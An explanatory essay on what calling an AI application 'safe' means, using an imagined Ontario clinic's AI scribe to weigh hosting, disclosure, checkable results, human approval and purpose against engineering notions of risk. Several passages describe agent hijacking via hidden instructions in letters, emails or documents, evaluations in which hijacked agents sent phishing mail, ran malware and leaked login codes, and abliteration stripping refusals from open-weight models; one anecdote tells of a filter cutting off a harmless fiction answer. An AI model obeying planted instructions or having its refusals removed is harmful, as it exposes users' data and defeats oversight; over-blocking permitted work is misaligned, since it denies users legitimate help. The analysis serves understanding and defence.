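# What "safe" means for an AI application: hosting, disclosure, checkable results, human approval and purpose as criteria

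## What does it mean to call an AI application safe?

An AI application is a trained computer model put to a particular use, together with the software, data, users, procedures and setting around it. Hospitals, government departments, aid agencies and publishers have to decide which AI applications to allow, and many rely on a short list of practical criteria. Five are common: the application runs on servers under an acceptable jurisdiction (hosting), people learn that AI is in use (disclosure), someone can check the results, a human makes the decision (human approval), and the purpose is acceptable. Organisations often call an application safe once it meets these criteria, which are combined from several published lists and were not issued as a set by any standards body.

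Engineers who work on aircraft, railways or medical devices use "safe" differently, to mean free from unacceptable risk of harm. They judge this by how a system behaves and how it fails. An application could meet all five criteria and still fail often, or miss several and rarely harm anyone.

### A scribe that meets all five criteria

Suppose a clinic in Ontario, Canada, buys an AI scribe, a program that records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and turns it into a clinical note. The supplier keeps the recordings on Canadian servers, and the doctor tells each patient about the software. The doctor was in the room, so they can compare the note with what the patient said, and they must approve it before it enters the medical record. The purpose is to reduce paperwork, which hardly anybody objects to. The scribe meets all five criteria, but does that make it safe?

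The clinic is imaginary, but Ontario has a real programme for buying AI scribes, which the province's auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined in a special report in May 2026. All 20 approved vendors' systems had produced at least one inaccuracy in the procurement tests, including invented, wrong and missing information, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Tech Newsday reported in *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* that the accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a system's score. A domestic presence in Ontario, a requirement looser than the hosting criterion but related to it, could contribute up to 30%.

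None of this shows that a patient came to harm. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors turned up in testing, not in doctors' offices. Tech Newsday noted that more than 5,000 physicians were taking part and nobody had reported harm to a patient. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the audit concerned systems from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. These are fair points against the headlines, but they leave most of the protection to the doctor's approval, which the auditor thought needed tightening. Her recommendations, as summarized by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, include making clinicians confirm that they have reviewed a note before it becomes final, along with formal bias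 testing and independent checks of vendors' security documents. The lack of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety, because a line missing from a note may cause harm months later, in another doctor's office, without anyone tracing it back to the software.

### Models, applications and agents

Calling an AI application safe is difficult partly because the word can apply to different things. The scribe contains a model, the trained system that does the summarising. Engineers make a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers against examples until it turns inputs into useful outputs. One model can serve many applications, so the one in the scribe may also write advertising copy and help with homework. The microphone, the note template, the length of the appointments and the doctor's habits all belong to the application. The British government's public-sector guidance, the *Data and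 AI Ethics Framework* (2025), lists the safety of the data, the model and the system separately. In this sense, a model is safe if it performs accurately even in unexpected conditions. The safety of the system also covers its users and the other systems around it.

An agent is an application in which the model's outputs trigger actions, often many in a row with no person in between. It may open files, send messages, fill in forms or buy things. If the scribe's supplier adds a feature that reads incoming referral letters and books appointments, the clinic now has an agent, perhaps without having decided to get one, and any earlier approval of the scribe may no longer describe the product. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) warn in *SAFE AI*, a set of tools for humanitarian organisations, that suppliers add AI capability to existing software through plug-ins, updates and agentic features.

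Agents carry a risk of their own called agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them, so anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try to plant instructions in it. A referral letter might contain a line in white type, invisible to the doctor, that directs the agent to send the patient's file to an outside address. According to a paper on AI security policy from Educated Guesswork, an attacker who can supply input to a model can deliberately trigger misbehaviour, and nobody yet knows how to eliminate that risk entirely. The clinic could meet the criteria for hosting, disclosure and purpose even during such an attack. Human approval would help only if it covered sending the file as well as the wording of the note.

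### Hazard, risk and who accepts it

Ibrahim Habli, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition follows an older tradition among engineers, who assume that complex technology is rarely, if ever, absolutely safe.

A hazard is a specific way harm could occur. Habli's example is a driving system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. For the scribe, one hazard is a note that omits a drug allergy. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and in the technical sense it is the two multiplied together. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one kind of error occurs in one note in a hundred and loses the patient an hour, while another occurs in one note in a million and causes 10,000 hours of illness, more than a year. Both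 average a hundredth of an hour lost per note. Few patients would regard them as the same risk, which is one reason the multiplication does not settle whether a risk is acceptable.

Habli insists that whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, not a technical one, because the answer depends on who is judging and what else they have to consider. Suppose an AI scribe omits an allergy from one note in 10,000. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would encounter the error about once in 500 working days and might reasonably think the software is excellent. But 5,000 doctors working at that pace would write 100,000 notes a day, and about ten of those notes would be missing an allergy. The doctor saves time and the ministry saves money, while the patient with the allergy bears the risk. Habli wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to help decide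 whether the benefits justify it.

People can be more or less confident that an application is safe, because nobody observes "freedom from unacceptable risk" directly. They infer it from the protections in place, the uncertainties they have admitted and the assumptions they have made. Engineers in safety-critical fields often set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

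General-purpose models make all of this harder. For a system with one narrow job, an analyst can list hazards and estimate their likelihood, though with difficulty. The developers of a general-purpose model often avoid naming a particular use, and an organisation that has a use in mind generally lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how often the model will go wrong. Our Ontario clinic, for example, knows its patients and its working day but has to rely on the supplier for much of the other information it needs.

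Habli also treats safety as a property of the whole system, one that depends on other software, hardware, the physical surroundings, the people involved and social conditions, such as a staff shortage that pushes a hospital to rely on technology. On this view, the same scribe could be safe at one clinic and unsafe at another with the same servers and approval button, because only the first gives its doctors time to read what the scribe writes.

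### Security, privacy, legality and trustworthiness

In everyday use, "safe" also covers several related ideas, the closest of which is security. Habli separates the two by intent. Unintended harm is an accident or incident, and malicious harm is a security event. Intent alone does not make harm a security event, since a surgeon means to cut and the expected benefit justifies the wound. If a scribe invents a diagnosis, that is an accident, while the planted line in the referral letter is an attack. The patient may suffer equally from either, but the defences differ because an attacker will look for the one case that the tests left out.

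Privacy concerns who gets hold of information and what they do with it. Organisations that handle personal data often carry out a data protection impact assessment. McElhinney and colleagues note that this assessment covers how an organisation collects, stores and protects data, but not whether the outputs are accurate or whether people can challenge decisions based on them. An AI scribe could protect every recording and still write down the wrong dose. Some writers count a breach of privacy as a safety harm, alongside discrimination and misinformation. Habli treats physical and psychological harm as central, and asks safety engineers to consider these other harms wherever they are causally relevant.

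Safety also differs from legality, because a lawful application can injure people and an unlawful one may have broken a paperwork rule without hurting anyone. Trustworthiness is the broadest of these terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose list McElhinney and colleagues adopt, names "safe" as one of seven attributes of a trustworthy system. The others are valid and reliable, secure and resilient, explainable, privacy-enhanced, fair, and accountable. Improving one attribute can weaken another. For instance, more privacy may reduce interpretability, and more fairness may reduce accuracy.

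Official usage does not follow these distinctions. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* includes accuracy, security, reliability and human control in safety, as well as protection from harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) begins by noting that researchers have no consensus on which research topics belong to the field. A buyer who asks whether a product is safe can therefore be satisfied by a truthful answer that covers only encryption.

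### Is safety a property of the model?

If safety depends on the whole system, perhaps nobody can call a model safe or unsafe by itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) come close to this view in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, such as a request to open a document before a deadline. The harm is in the document, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developers would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Disinformation is similar, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of true news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, belong mostly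 outside the model.

Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they say it holds less strongly for accidents, bias and prompt injection. Even within misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They also accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. The scribe's inventions seem closer to that problem than to phishing, because how often a model makes things up depends partly on the model itself, whichever clinic uses it.

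Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either do not help. O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly about the level at which one can ask whether AI is safe, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Their remaining disagreement is about whether someone worried about a harm should look first at the model or at its surroundings.

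Later work has tended to use both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) takes up the point about missing context. Because the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, a system without that information will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. The paper proposes verifying users and restricting risky outputs to those who pass, though the proposal is still only high-level. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts safeguards by whether they act on the training data, on the model, or around the model after release, and recommends combining them because each kind fails in its own way when used alone.

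A filter that judges text without context can block harmless answers. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, wrote about developers who had come to rely on protections such as filters to argue that their risk was acceptable. One reader replied that the AI model Claude Opus had stopped mid-sentence while answering a question about how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The sentence had reached "biological monitoring" and "enhanced", and the reader guessed that the setting's genetically engineered catboys and catgirls had triggered a filter against bioengineering.

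A good test result for a model is evidence about every application that contains it, but never all the evidence, because it doesn't cover the setting in which the model is used. Most of the five criteria describe that setting. An organisation choosing an application could confirm that it meets the criteria for hosting, disclosure, human approval and purpose without learning how often the model is wrong.

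### Safe by what standard?

The researcher David Manheim starts from engineering practice. Before engineers call a metal rod safe, they specify how much weight it has to withstand, for how long, and within what range of temperatures. Then they give it a test that it can fail. Manheim argues that language models have no such specification. Their possible uses are open-ended, people keep finding new ways for them to go wrong, and even good red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) only checks for failures that somebody has already thought of. If nothing would count as a failure, it is meaningless to say that a model passed or that it is "good enough for consumer use". Manheim goes further and calls a model unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what it is safe for and showing that it meets a relevant standard.

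A commenter objected to that last step with the example of two identical cars with identical rods, one in a world with a safety standard for rods and one in a world without. The cars are equally safe, even though fitting a rod without a standard may be foolish. Manheim largely accepted this and replied that the point had been about people's claims and their confidence. On that reading, Manheim agrees with Habli that a missing standard doesn't change the risk but removes the grounds for saying the risk is low.

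The same commenter added that a standard only helps if it is reasonable. The five criteria do set tests that an application can clearly fail, such as whether its servers are in Canada. But a rod's rating concerns the loads that break rods, and it is far from obvious that the location of a server or a notice on a waiting-room wall has a similar connection to the ways a scribe injures patients.

### Where the five criteria come from

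Three published lists show how the criteria arise and how unevenly the lists cover them. *Work with the right tools*, from the scientific publisher Frontiers, gives researchers six questions to ask about an AI tool: what it does, where its training data comes from, how it protects the user's data, whether they can trace and verify its outputs, who is accountable, and what they may share with it. The SAFE AI tools and the British framework are much longer and cover whole projects.

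| Criterion | *Work with the right tools* | McElhinney and colleagues | *Data and AI Ethics Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Local systems, or no AI, for content that must not become public | Questions about hosting, suppliers and independence, especially in conflicts | A remark on data residency rules, under environmental sustainability |
| Disclosure | Not among the six questions | A right to know for everyone the system affects, including people who never use it | Disclosure when AI has produced an output; public records of algorithmic tools |
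| Checkable results | Citations, links and version numbers | Evidence that lets the organisation or an independent reviewer verify the supplier's claims | Someone verifies the outputs of language models for errors and bias |
| Human approval | Not among the six questions | Staff who can override, pause or stop the system in practice | A person makes the final decision where it could significantly affect people |
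| Purpose | A clear description of function and limits | A problem that staff can describe without mentioning AI | A clear purpose and a public benefit |

Purpose and checkable results appear in all three lists. Disclosure and human approval appear in two, though the wider Frontiers framework that contains the six questions does mention transparency and active judgement. Each list touches on hosting, but none makes it a general condition, and their reasons for mentioning it have little in common. Frontiers is concerned about confidential manuscripts and data. McElhinney and colleagues worry that an aid agency's choice of host could align it, or seem to align it, with one side in a war. The British remark is part of advice on running computations where the electricity is cleaner.

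The same criterion can also cover different checks. A researcher who follows a citation, an aid agency that examines a supplier's test data and a civil servant who reads through a draft are all checking results, but they would catch different mistakes. The five criteria also leave out accountability, meaning that somebody answers for the outcome, which all three lists include. Both of the longer lists also include a way for the people affected to challenge a decision.

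Of the three lists, the one from Frontiers comes closest to defining "safe". Its guidance states that "safe tools" let a user see or reproduce how a result came about, and it tells researchers to treat a tool as high-risk if the answers to its questions are unclear. It also supplies a prompt for putting the questions to the tool, with a warning that the replies are only a starting point. The other two lists claim less. McElhinney and colleagues write that the questions in their impact assessment "are not a checklist", and that their framework confers no certification. In the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, safety is one of seven principles, with disclosure placed under transparency and the human decision under accountability. The guidance acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that a generative AI system is entirely safe. Organisations mostly decide for themselves that a tool is safe because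 it meets the criteria they ask about.

Two questions help to judge how a criterion relates to safety. The first is whether an application could be safe without meeting it. A program that suggests spellings is harmless without anyone's formal approval, so human approval cannot be part of what "safe" means everywhere. The second is whether an application could meet the criterion and still be unsafe. An agent on a domestic server is unsafe if it obeys a stranger's hidden instructions, so domestic hosting does not guarantee safety. A criterion can be worth having even if the answer to both questions is yes. Some people travel unhurt without seat belts and others die wearing them, but casualty counts show that seat belts save lives.

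## Does it matter where an AI application is hosted?

People who ask for an AI application to be "hosted here" usually want to keep information confidential and be sure the service will still be available next year. The phrase can mean four things: that data is stored and processed in the country (data residency), that only domestic courts can order its release, that a domestic company runs the service with its own staff, or that nobody abroad can change or withdraw the model. A supplier can truthfully say that its servers are in the country without guaranteeing any of the other three.

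### Following one request

Suppose the Ontario clinic buys its scribe from a Toronto company, which rents servers in Montreal from the Canadian subsidiary of an American cloud provider. When an appointment ends, the software transcribes the recording and builds a prompt from the transcript, instructions about the note's format and perhaps some of the patient's earlier records. All the data is still in Canada at this point, but the cloud provider's engineers can administer the machines, and the provider's parent company is subject to American courts.

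Next, the software calls the model. If the Toronto company doesn't run its own model, it sends the prompt to a developer that does, whose data centre may be in Virginia. The developer sends back a note and may keep a copy of the exchange for some weeks to check for misuse. The supplier could still say that it keeps the recordings on Canadian servers, because only the transcript went abroad. The developer also decides which version of the model answers. If it replaces that version overnight, the clinic gets differently written notes the next morning, which may be better or worse, even though the hosting hasn't changed.

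Each request leaves data behind in logs and backups. Logs record who used the scribe and when, and sometimes include the text itself. Backups are kept at a second site, deliberately far from the first, and may survive after the clinic deletes the original. A subcontractor's support technician who logs in from another country to fix a fault can also read a record while it remains stored in Montreal.

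The clinic would have to ask about each of these places and companies separately. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain a useful list of questions for auditors of cloud services, who should ask for the street address of every site that holds primary data, backups, disaster-recovery copies or logs, diagrams of where the data flows, and a list of the subcontractors with access to it. The annexes also count metadata and telemetry (measurements of how people use a service) as customer data, while a supplier's promise about "your data" may not cover them.

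### Courts that reach across borders

People usually doubt promises of local storage because of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. American investigators obtain data by serving a warrant or another legal order on the provider. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* explains that a provider under US jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control even when it stores that data outside the United States. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, the University of Cologne examined the question for the German interior ministry and concluded that the Act covers data in European data centres. An American provider's building in Montreal therefore gives the clinic data residency but doesn't shield its records from an American court.

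Encryption helps with stored files if only the customer holds the key, since the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. It helps less during the model call, because a model usually has to work on readable text.

American prosecutors have this legal power, but that is little evidence that they use it often or take much interest in a family doctor's notes. An ordinary mistake in a note may well be more likely to harm the clinic's patients. A foreign ministry or a refugee agency has more reason to worry about it.

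Choosing a European provider doesn't settle the matter either, as a dispute in Ontario shows. On 19 April 2024, a court there ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to produce subscriber and account data linked to certain internet addresses. The servers belonged to other OVH subsidiaries, outside Canada. OVHcloud (2026) maintains that each subsidiary is legally independent and that the law of the country where data is stored should apply to it. The company wants Canada to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence, and says French authorities would process such a request within weeks. The Canadian authorities have instead charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. OVHcloud confirmed the charges on 31 July 2026 and intends to contest them.

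This unfinished case can be read as reassuring or worrying. OVHcloud has protected its customers by holding out for more than two years, though this led to criminal charges. The investigators also asked for account details, not the contents of anybody's files. But many cloud companies advertise separate subsidiaries as a defence against foreign law, and Clubic's *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud* points out that a Canadian victory would badly weaken that argument.

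In a copyright suit brought by Canadian news publishers, Ontario's Court of Appeal also confirmed that the province's courts have jurisdiction over OpenAI companies with no physical presence there (Bennett Jones, *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI*, 2026). The lower-court judge had relied on factors including contracts and advertising in Ontario and the use of Ontario users' data. The ruling concerns who can be sued, not who must hand over records, but it treats location in much the same way. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat considers complete digital sovereignty impossible for the government because the digital world is so interconnected (quoted in Bernier, *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty*, 2026).

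### A model that someone else can withdraw

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it could not identify users' nationality in real time. The company called the matter a misunderstanding and expected to resolve it. A European hospital using the models would have lost access to them even if it kept all its records in Frankfurt.

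Open-weight models avoid this problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, for anyone to download. An organisation with its own copy can keep running the model whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides.

### The EU's four assurance levels

Nine days before the Anthropic episode, the European Commission had proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) to reduce this kind of dependence. The act would require public bodies, with some exceptions, to use only cloud services that had reached one of four "Union assurance levels". Its definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely (WSGR Data Advisor, *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud*, 2026), so the levels could apply to a public hospital's scribe. The last column gives the Commission's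 working assumptions about how much public-sector computing would need each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Providers under foreign control | Evidence | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; servers and customer data there unless the customer requires otherwise | Allowed, if their home country doesn't make them report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them | Provider's self-assessment | 70% |
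| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU as well; a full list of software components | Allowed, if they can prevent foreign access to data and foreign disruption of the service | Independent audit | 20% |
| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens | Excluded, except from countries that the Commission has recognised | Independent audit | 9% |
| 4 | The highest grade of cybersecurity certificate; effective control over the software | Excluded | Independent audit | 1% |

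Level 1 is mostly about data residency. An American provider could meet it with a data centre in Frankfurt while remaining subject to the CLOUD Act, and most public bodies would need nothing stricter. Level 2 would require the provider to prevent its own government from accessing customers' data, which is hard to reconcile with its obligation under the CLOUD Act to hand that data over. Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, conceded that American firms would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the Act is in force.

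European companies would have obligations too. From level 2 upwards, a provider with subsidiaries outside the EU must keep them legally, technically and organisationally separate from the European parent. OVHcloud is defending this kind of separation in Canada, and a conviction there would raise doubts about how effective the requirement can be. The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a fully "sovereign" service could run on imported chips.

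The levels have a forerunner in SEAL, the scale the Commission used to grade bidders when it tendered for its own cloud services in 2025. SEAL runs from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full digital sovereignty). According to Digital Magazin, the Commission drew up eight sovereignty criteria for the tender and in April 2026 gave the contracts to four groups made up mostly of European providers. Each criterion had its own SEAL grade, so a bidder could do well on data and less well on its supply chain. The proposed Act is stricter in this respect, because a provider that fails one requirement of a level cannot reach that level or any above it.

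The Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text. Mondaq considers adoption unlikely before 2027. On 11 November 2026, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act presented a draft report, which is not Parliament's final position. They warned of "sovereignty washing" and called for common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They also proposed requiring private companies in critical sectors to assess which of their activities need level 2 or above, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

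Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some interested parties, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Irion and Warso, in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), expect the proposal to preserve the status quo.

The Commission separates hosting from safety. Its explanatory memorandum says that the existing AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but does not cover sovereignty, the subject of the new proposal. The criteria for the four levels include a cybersecurity certificate for the cloud service, but no test of how often an AI system is wrong or how easily an attacker can hijack it, so a scribe that invents diagnoses could reach level 4.

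### What stays the same when a model moves

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek did not operate the machines and had no need to see the prompts, so an American buyer with a strict hosting rule would have had little reason to object.

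In one part of the evaluation, CAISI built agents on the models, gave them tasks in a simulated environment and tried to hijack them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times likelier to follow the malicious instructions than the US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Ticong reports that in one task, the older DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

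There are good reasons for caution about these results. CAISI is a US government body that was carrying out a presidential plan to assess "adversary" AI, and the commerce secretary announced the findings as evidence that "American AI dominates". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted that CAISI called the results preliminary and acknowledged limitations in its methods. A ratio of 12 doesn't measure how often an agent will fail in a real office. CAISI also did not compare the same model running in China and in America, so it did not isolate the effect of location. But the weakness was still there when the model ran on CAISI's machines.

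Political slant also seems to be built into a model's weights. Misleading Chinese government claims appeared in 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Ticong infers from the local set-up that the claims come from the model, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. A Canadian service for Chinese-speaking patients that used such a model would have this problem wherever its servers were.

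But the developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to security. In July 2026 CAISI published test results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which it had again run on its own cloud servers. The testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI then used an automated system that keeps developing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weak evidence for ranking the models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that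 participants hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once. Still, a buyer who looked only at the countries of the servers and the developer would have treated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models as equivalent.

### Safeguards on a self-hosted model

The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows what an organisation may lose by running a model itself. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and it can add further protections to its online service, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. CAISI tested the security of the American closed models with these added protections switched on, as the public gets them. It tested the open-weight models without any, to match what an organisation would have if it downloaded the weights and added nothing. It did not test Z.ai's own service and says results there might differ. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Chinese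 models, but it is realistic for a buyer choosing between an American service and a downloaded model.

Trained refusals are not secure in an open-weight model either, because anyone who has the weights can change them to remove the refusals, for example with a technique called abliteration. NIST therefore warns that people can circumvent the safeguards of a self-hosted open-weight model however well it resists manipulation through prompts. Even with its refusals intact, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks in which an agent had to build working attack code, though it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. The clinic has no reason to remove the refusals from its own scribe, but an intruder or a disgruntled employee with access to the server might do so, and no outside provider would be monitoring the system.

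### What local hosting gains and costs

If the clinic ran an open-weight model on its own machines, patients' words would never have to leave the building. No foreign provider would hold the data, although Ontario's courts could still order the clinic to produce it. The scribe would keep working if a developer withdrew the model or the internet connection failed. The model would also stay the same until the clinic chose to change it, so the results of a test in March would still apply in September.

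One drawback is a narrower choice of models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. In June, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released the previous December. A model half a year behind may be good enough to write up a conversation about a sore knee. It may also be cheap to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

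Hosting an AI application without the cloud takes equipment and staff. A small language model can run on an ordinary computer, but large ones need powerful servers, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that companies without the cloud face high costs and lose flexibility. Estimates for whole economies vary widely. The Commission puts the cost of its proposed Act at no more than €18 billion, while the estimate in a think tank report covered by ITPro is €115 billion over ten years, most of it for redesigning software. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for that report, which is a reason for some suspicion of the higher figure.

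The loss of the provider's monitoring is harder to estimate. A company that serves thousands of customers can notice an attack on one of them and block it for the rest. To do so, it has to inspect what customers send, at least by machine, and usually has to store some of it for a while. The clinic therefore can't easily keep its prompts from the provider and still have the provider monitor them for attacks. A clinic without security staff may also defend a server less well than a large cloud company would.

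Some arrangements fall in between. A domestic cloud company can run an open-weight model for many clinics and do some of the monitoring itself. Google works with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales, and Mondaq regards this kind of partnership as the realistic route to level 3 for an American provider. Amazon offers a European cloud separate from its other regions, but ITPro reports continuing concern that the CLOUD Act applies to such services from American firms.

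The safest arrangement depends on what the application does. A hijacker could do little with a scribe that only drafts notes, so the clinic could reasonably put confidentiality first and host it in the building. If the scribe also reads referral letters from strangers and can send files, resistance to hijacking matters more, and a well-defended model in Virginia might protect patients better than an easily hijacked one in the clinic's basement.

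## What does disclosing the use of AI protect people from?

Suppose the Ontario clinic starts using AI for more than its notes. A voice agent answers the phone, a language model writes the leaflet on living with diabetes, and another program ranks referrals so that the specialist sees urgent patients first. The clinic could tell callers that they are talking to a machine, state on the leaflet that a language model wrote it, and tell patients that software helped to set their place in the queue. These are all disclosures, but they differ in what a patient can do with the information.

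A caller who learns that the voice is artificial can hang up, ask for a person, or withhold something they would tell only a person. A reader who learns that a leaflet was written with AI can trust it a little less or check the advice with a pharmacist. A patient who learns that software helped rank them in a queue can do little with that fact alone. They need the reasons for their ranking, and then someone with the power to change it.

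Sometimes people can't act on a disclosure, so the clinic's honesty doesn't reduce their risk of harm. A caller in pain, with no other clinic nearby and no human on the line, will talk to the machine anyway. A patient who learns about the ranking but has nobody to appeal to will wait just as long.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires several kinds of disclosure. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that its purpose is to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and fraud, and to help people make informed decisions. Some duties apply to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use them.

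| What Article 50 requires | Who must do it | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | Cases where this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | Standard editing; changes that leave the meaning largely intact | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
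| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | Lawful use against crime | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter form of label for art, satire and fiction | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-generated or altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text with human review and editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

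The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later date for marking when it amended the AI Act in July, giving providers of existing systems four more months. That date has now passed. The other duties in the table got no extension. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

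The machine-readable mark is meant for software, so a person looking at the picture may see nothing unusual. A company that publishes a deepfake (an image, recording or video that resembles something real and could pass as authentic) must therefore add a visible or audible label. Any notice must reach people by the time they first encounter the system or its output, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough.

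The duty to announce an AI system covers only systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange with people, in which the system communicates with them directly. It does not cover software that works in the background. If our clinic were in Belgium, its voice agent would have to introduce itself, but its scribe probably would not, because a scribe listens to patients without conversing with them. The labelling rule for text wouldn't apply to the finished note either, because the note is not published, though the supplier might have to put a machine-readable mark in it. Privacy law may well require the clinic to tell patients about the recording. But Article 50 is mainly about deception, so it does little to protect patients from errors, such as a scribe noting a drug allergy they don't have.

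Even a compulsory notice may contain very little information. Article 50 requires deployers of emotion recognition to tell people that the system is operating, but not why. A shopper who reads on a sign that a camera is assessing their mood can leave the shop, but can't learn from the sign whether the shop wants to improve its lighting or pick out people who look easy to sell to.

Labels also depend on the honesty of whoever has to apply them. Article 50 gives the authorities grounds to fine a company that hides its use of AI, and the marks may help platforms detect some material automatically. But a fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money is already breaking the law and has no reason to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. People who get used to seeing labels might also assume an unlabelled video is genuine.

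### When human review removes the label

A deployer does not have to disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest if two conditions hold. Somebody must have reviewed the text or an editor must control its content, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Meeting the human approval criterion can therefore remove the duty to meet the disclosure criterion.

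The rule covers many kinds of writing, and the guidelines' examples include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council, a listed company's report to investors and a weather service's storm warning on social media. The weather service must label the warning if it posts it without review, but a public safety warning needs no label if an official examines and approves it and the responsible agency answers for it.

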